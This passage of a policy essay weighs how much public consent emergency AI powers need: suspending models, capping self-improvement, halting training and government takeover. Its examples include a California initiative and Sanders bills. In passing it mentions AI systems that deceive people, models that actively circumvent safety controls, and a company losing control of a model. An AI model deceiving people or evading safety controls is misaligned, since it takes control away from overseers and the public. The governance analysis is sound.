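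The difference could matter soon. Amodei writes that AI is already passing human ability "in domain after domain," so an official could argue that some existing models match people across a broad range of tasks. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the capacity to deceive humans. Ordinary chatbots can deceive people, so a strict official could apply this wording to much of the market, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

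A halt has lasting effects if other countries carry on, even though the government can lift it and companies can start training again. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a three-month halt would use up part of the lead and a two-year halt all of it. A later majority could end the halt but not restore the lead. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason.

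An international agreement would ease that problem but make the halt harder to end in another way, because a new majority that wanted to resume training would have to break a promise to other countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan at least includes a way to end the pause, although someone would have to decide when the talks had failed.

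Under the trustee standard, a halt like this needs regular renewal votes because it could easily outlast the legislators who approved it. The votes should come often enough for members to end the halt while doing so still makes a difference. If the lead is worth protecting and lasts less than a year, an annual vote would come too late.

### A government takeover

Minimalists have as much reason as deliberative democrats to worry about a government takeover of the leading AI models. The government would then control tools that hundreds of millions of people use to find information, write and work. It could slow down its opponents' campaigns or have the models present its record favorably. Elections would continue, but voters would find it harder to remove the people in charge, and their power to do so is the one thing the minimalist standard has to protect.

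Legislators would also have trouble judging in advance how much power they were handing over. If a capability jump triggers the takeover, the government gets the models just when they have become much more powerful. A legislator who voted for the plan in 2027 might imagine control over a good chatbot and a few data centers. By 2031 the same text could give a president control over systems that do most of the country's scientific research. A jump also makes the other three plans more consequential, but it doesn't give the official a more powerful tool to use on everyone else.

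A law could reduce these dangers by putting the models under a board that the president can't dismiss, forbidding any use of them in politics, and returning them to their owners after 60 days unless the legislature votes to extend that period. A plan with those limits might satisfy the trustee standard, but a vague clause about "taking necessary control" would not.

The government probably couldn't do this lawfully without such a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. A government stake in AI companies could give the public a share of the profits without letting officials run the models. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) mentions a proposal from Sanders to pay Americans $1,000 a year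 from such a stake.

### Asking more of drastic plans

Under a graded standard, a plan needs more public understanding the more drastic it is and the harder it is to reverse. For the suspension, legislators might only have to publish the law and answer objections. For the cap, they might add open hearings and a mini-public on how much progress to give up for safety. For the halt or the takeover, they would need a debate wide enough that most people knew about the plan and had some idea of what they could lose. A country can't hold such a debate about every law, but it will seldom consider a plan this drastic.

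People already expect something similar from doctors. A nurse can take a patient's temperature once the patient nods, but a surgeon has to explain the risks before removing a kidney. The comparison also illustrates the argument from abuse. A careless or dishonest person can do much more harm with a scalpel than with a thermometer, so it is worth taking more time to decide who holds the scalpel and why.

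Each standard offers some support for grading. Minimalists ask losers to wait for the next election, but waiting is worth less to people whose loss is permanent. On the trustee standard, a legislator is less likely to take care over a plan nobody is watching, which matters more when the plan can do more damage. Deliberative democrats think officials owe people reasons, and someone who may lose her livelihood for years has a stronger claim to hear those reasons beforehand.

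American law already requires more explicit authorization for some delegations of power than for others. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a "major question." Caputo is discussing whether to delegate AI governance decisions to AI systems, but the same rules would apply to a human regulator with the power to cap AI self-improvement. These rules require Congress to write the law clearly, but they don't require the public to know what it says. Caputo separately argues that public participation makes agencies' rules better informed and more legitimate.

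The case for grading also depends on how much time there is. Suppose, using invented figures, that six months of public debate would lower the chance of a government abusing a new power from 10% to 4%, and that an emergency has a 5% chance of occurring during those six months.

| Plan | Harm if the government abuses the power | Expected harm that debate prevents | Harm if an emergency comes before the plan | Expected harm from waiting |
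|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 10 | 0.6 | 100 | 5 |
| Takeover | 1,000 | 60 | 400 | 20 |

With these numbers, the legislature should pass the suspension right away but debate the takeover for six months. If the chance of an emergency during the debate were above 15%, waiting would do more harm than good even for the takeover. So two people who agree that drastic plans deserve more scrutiny may still disagree about whether to hold a debate if one expects a capability jump next spring and the other expects it in ten years.

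### Who assigns the grade, and whether there is time

The people who want to pass a plan will often be the ones who decide how drastic it is. A government in a hurry can describe a takeover as "temporary stewardship" and say that a committee hearing is enough. It can also divide a drastic plan into mild ones. One law might let an official suspend a model, another might let the official inspect the data center, and a third might let the official appoint its managers. Each could pass quietly, but together they would amount to a takeover.

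A legislature can make it harder to pass a drastic plan through the easier process by basing the plan's grade on features anyone can find in the text. Any plan that has no end date or covers more than one company could count as drastic. Sponsors who wanted the easier process would then have to write a narrower law, which would be an improvement even if nobody outside the legislature noticed. Courts could settle disputes over the grade, as they do over what counts as a major question, but only after someone sued, and judges would also have plenty of discretion.

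A debate that ends before an emergency doesn't slow down the official who later uses the law. This weakens another objection to a graded standard, which is that the most drastic plans may be the most urgent, so the standard would impose the slowest process where delay is most dangerous.

Suspending a malfunctioning model is the mildest of these four plans and the most urgent, because the model can do damage every hour. Training a new model usually takes weeks or months, so a government that wants to stop training has longer to decide. The objection is most serious for a takeover, for example if a company has lost control of a model and its managers refuse to cooperate.

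A legislature can also pass the mild plans first and use them to gain time. If the suspension became law this winter and a jump came while the country was still debating a halt, the secretary could suspend the most dangerous model for a week while legislators decided what to do. That would not help much if several companies had dangerous models or if a week was too short. Passing the mild plans first also tempts officials to stretch the powers they already have, which they may find easier than arguing for stronger ones.

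### The cost of having no plan

Deciding not to authorize anything also has consequences, and the public may understand them no better than it understands a shutdown law. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report from October, found that American officials have no lawful way to cut the power to a runaway AI system quickly. In an emergency, they would have to persuade the company to cooperate, break the law or stretch an old statute, as the Commerce Department did in June.

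This is a good argument for having some plan, but supporters of a bad plan can use it just as easily. Legislators should therefore compare a shutdown law with no end date to the same law with an end date, not only to having no law.

How much harm doing nothing causes also depends on what companies would do by themselves. A company whose model is visibly hurting customers will often switch it off, because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity. But a company that slows its research alone may only fall behind. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei as favoring an attempt to slow down if other countries did. If they meant it, a cap could help companies do something they already want to do but can't do separately.

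### Asking voters directly

Californians can pass laws by ballot initiative without going through the legislature, which might seem the most direct way to get public consent for an emergency power. In December 2025, Alexander Oldham filed initiative 25-0034, which would have created a state AI safety commission with seven members. The amended text, Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, gave the commission two powers that resemble the plans above:

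- It could delay a company's "capability expansion," which included enabling recursive self-improvement, for up to 180 days. It could do this only if the company's safety plan was inadequate and another company had shown that better practices were feasible. It could never delay the whole industry.
- It could issue emergency orders with immediate effect if it had substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of safety controls. An order would lapse within 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and published findings, in which case it could extend the order for up to 60 days. A company could ask for a court hearing within 72 hours.

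These time limits were much stricter than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. But the delay power would have been useless in a jump that caught every company equally unprepared, because no company would have had better practices to compare the others with. The commission would have had to wait until it could justify an emergency order.

The measure never reached the ballot, so voters never decided on it. It needed signatures from 546,651 registered voters, according to the California Secretary of State. Hackeling (2026) records in *Initiative*, an official notice to county election offices, that Oldham withdrew it on February 26, 2026, about three weeks after the state cleared it for circulation.

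Money is one obstacle to this route. Ballotpedia (2025) puts the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature, which would have come to about $8.2 million for Oldham's measure. The campaign for another initiative, which would have let a state board reverse nonprofits' conversions into for-profit companies, publicly asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for funding. If a public vote on AI powers requires a wealthy sponsor, wealthy people will have a lot of influence over which powers voters consider.

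Signatures would also have been weak evidence that people understood the plan. The official summary for petitions, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), mentions the commission, the safety plans and the power to limit capability expansions, but not the emergency orders. Someone could have signed without learning about the most drastic power in the measure. A longer official analysis, the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), covers the orders, and a campaign might have publicized them. But the San Diego exit poll of 2008 suggests that few voters would have remembered the details.

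The measure would also have let officials set much of their own trigger. The commission would have defined by regulation how capable a model had to be before the law applied and what counted as catastrophic harm. Until then, Oldham's temporary definition would have required, for example, ten deaths that had occurred or were imminent, but the text explicitly allowed the commission to choose a lower threshold later. The courts would have been the main check on officials relaxing the strict trigger that voters had approved.

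Fixing the trigger permanently would have caused a different problem. One of the temporary tests for a capability expansion was a 20% improvement on any of several benchmarks, including MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Leading models already scored about 90% on MMLU, so a 20% improvement would have required a score above 100%. Other tests, such as the computing power used in training, would still have worked, but a capability trigger needs regular updates. A legislature could let the agency propose updates and vote on any that would widen the agency's emergency powers.

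### Public buy-in as a condition for going ahead

The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, calls for public consent at a different point, before a ban on developing superintelligence ends rather than before it begins. Sanders quotes its call for the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be safe, as well as "strong public buy-in." Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI research.

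A graded standard could reasonably require more consent for building superintelligence than for stopping, because building it may be impossible to undo, while a country that waits can still build it later. Companies also never asked the public whether it wanted to run the risk, so a ban might take away a freedom they had no right to use.

The argument is weaker if waiting leads to deaths. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine. If he is right, then during a long ban some people will die of diseases that a more capable system could have cured, and no later vote can help them. They would have as much reason to ask for a say in the ban as others have to ask for one in ending it.

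"Strong" also needs a definition. It could mean 60% in a referendum, a steady majority in polls, or approval in several countries. The choice could lengthen the ban by decades, and whoever judged whether the public had agreed would hold much of the power to end the ban.

Sanders's data center bill, from March 2026, specifies more clearly how its moratorium would end. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. One condition is that affected communities must be able to approve or reject a data center, which would give residents a direct say over nearby sites but not over the national moratorium. A later Congress could disregard the conditions and repeal the act, though a president who supported the moratorium could veto the repeal. If Congress did nothing, the moratorium would continue,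 whereas emergency powers under Ackerman's escalator would lapse.

Sanders has come close to defending a consent standard. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," he said in the announcement from his Senate office. But his superintelligence bill leaves the decisions to Congress and a new department with expert advisers, and people elsewhere would have a say only through agreements between governments. He argues that companies shouldn't make these decisions, but he doesn't say how much the public must understand before its representatives make them.

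In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders also pointed to the November election. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message." Treating these votes as a mandate for banning superintelligence has the usual weakness that a person may vote against a data center because she is worried about her electricity bill and have no opinion about superintelligence. Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll is more relevant, but someone who sees that risk may still oppose a ban.

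Voters at least had a chance to hear about the ban, because its sponsors unveiled it six weeks before the election. According to Gioino, the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. A year of hearings on the bill could come closer to the debate a halt needs than anything Congress has done so far.

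### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies have started to set limits without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He explains, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people." They want AI labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

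No electorate authorized either decision, but it isn't clear that Anthropic needed permission, because postponing its own product doesn't force anyone to do anything. The delay is also short and easy to reverse, so under a graded standard it would need very little public understanding even if a government had ordered it.

OpenAI's proposal differs because it affects everyone. If the leading labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, they also decide how much risk other people run and how much progress they give up. Casar objects to leaving this to companies' own tolerance for risk, which, he told Roll Call, "is not how this works in any other industry." If the agreement is meant to settle the matter for the public, it fails even the minimalist standard, because voters can't remove the people who make it. It could still be a useful first draft of a law.

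Some companies had already adopted something like contingency plans. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists earlier promises by Meta to "stop development," by OpenAI to "halt further development," and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models, if their technology outran their safeguards. Each promise has a trigger and an action, but the company decides whether the trigger has occurred and can rewrite the promise when it becomes expensive. Congress could turn such a promise into law, require an outside evaluator to judge whether the trigger has occurred, and require a public vote on any change. The company would then have to keep the promise, and voters could remove the legislators who set its terms.
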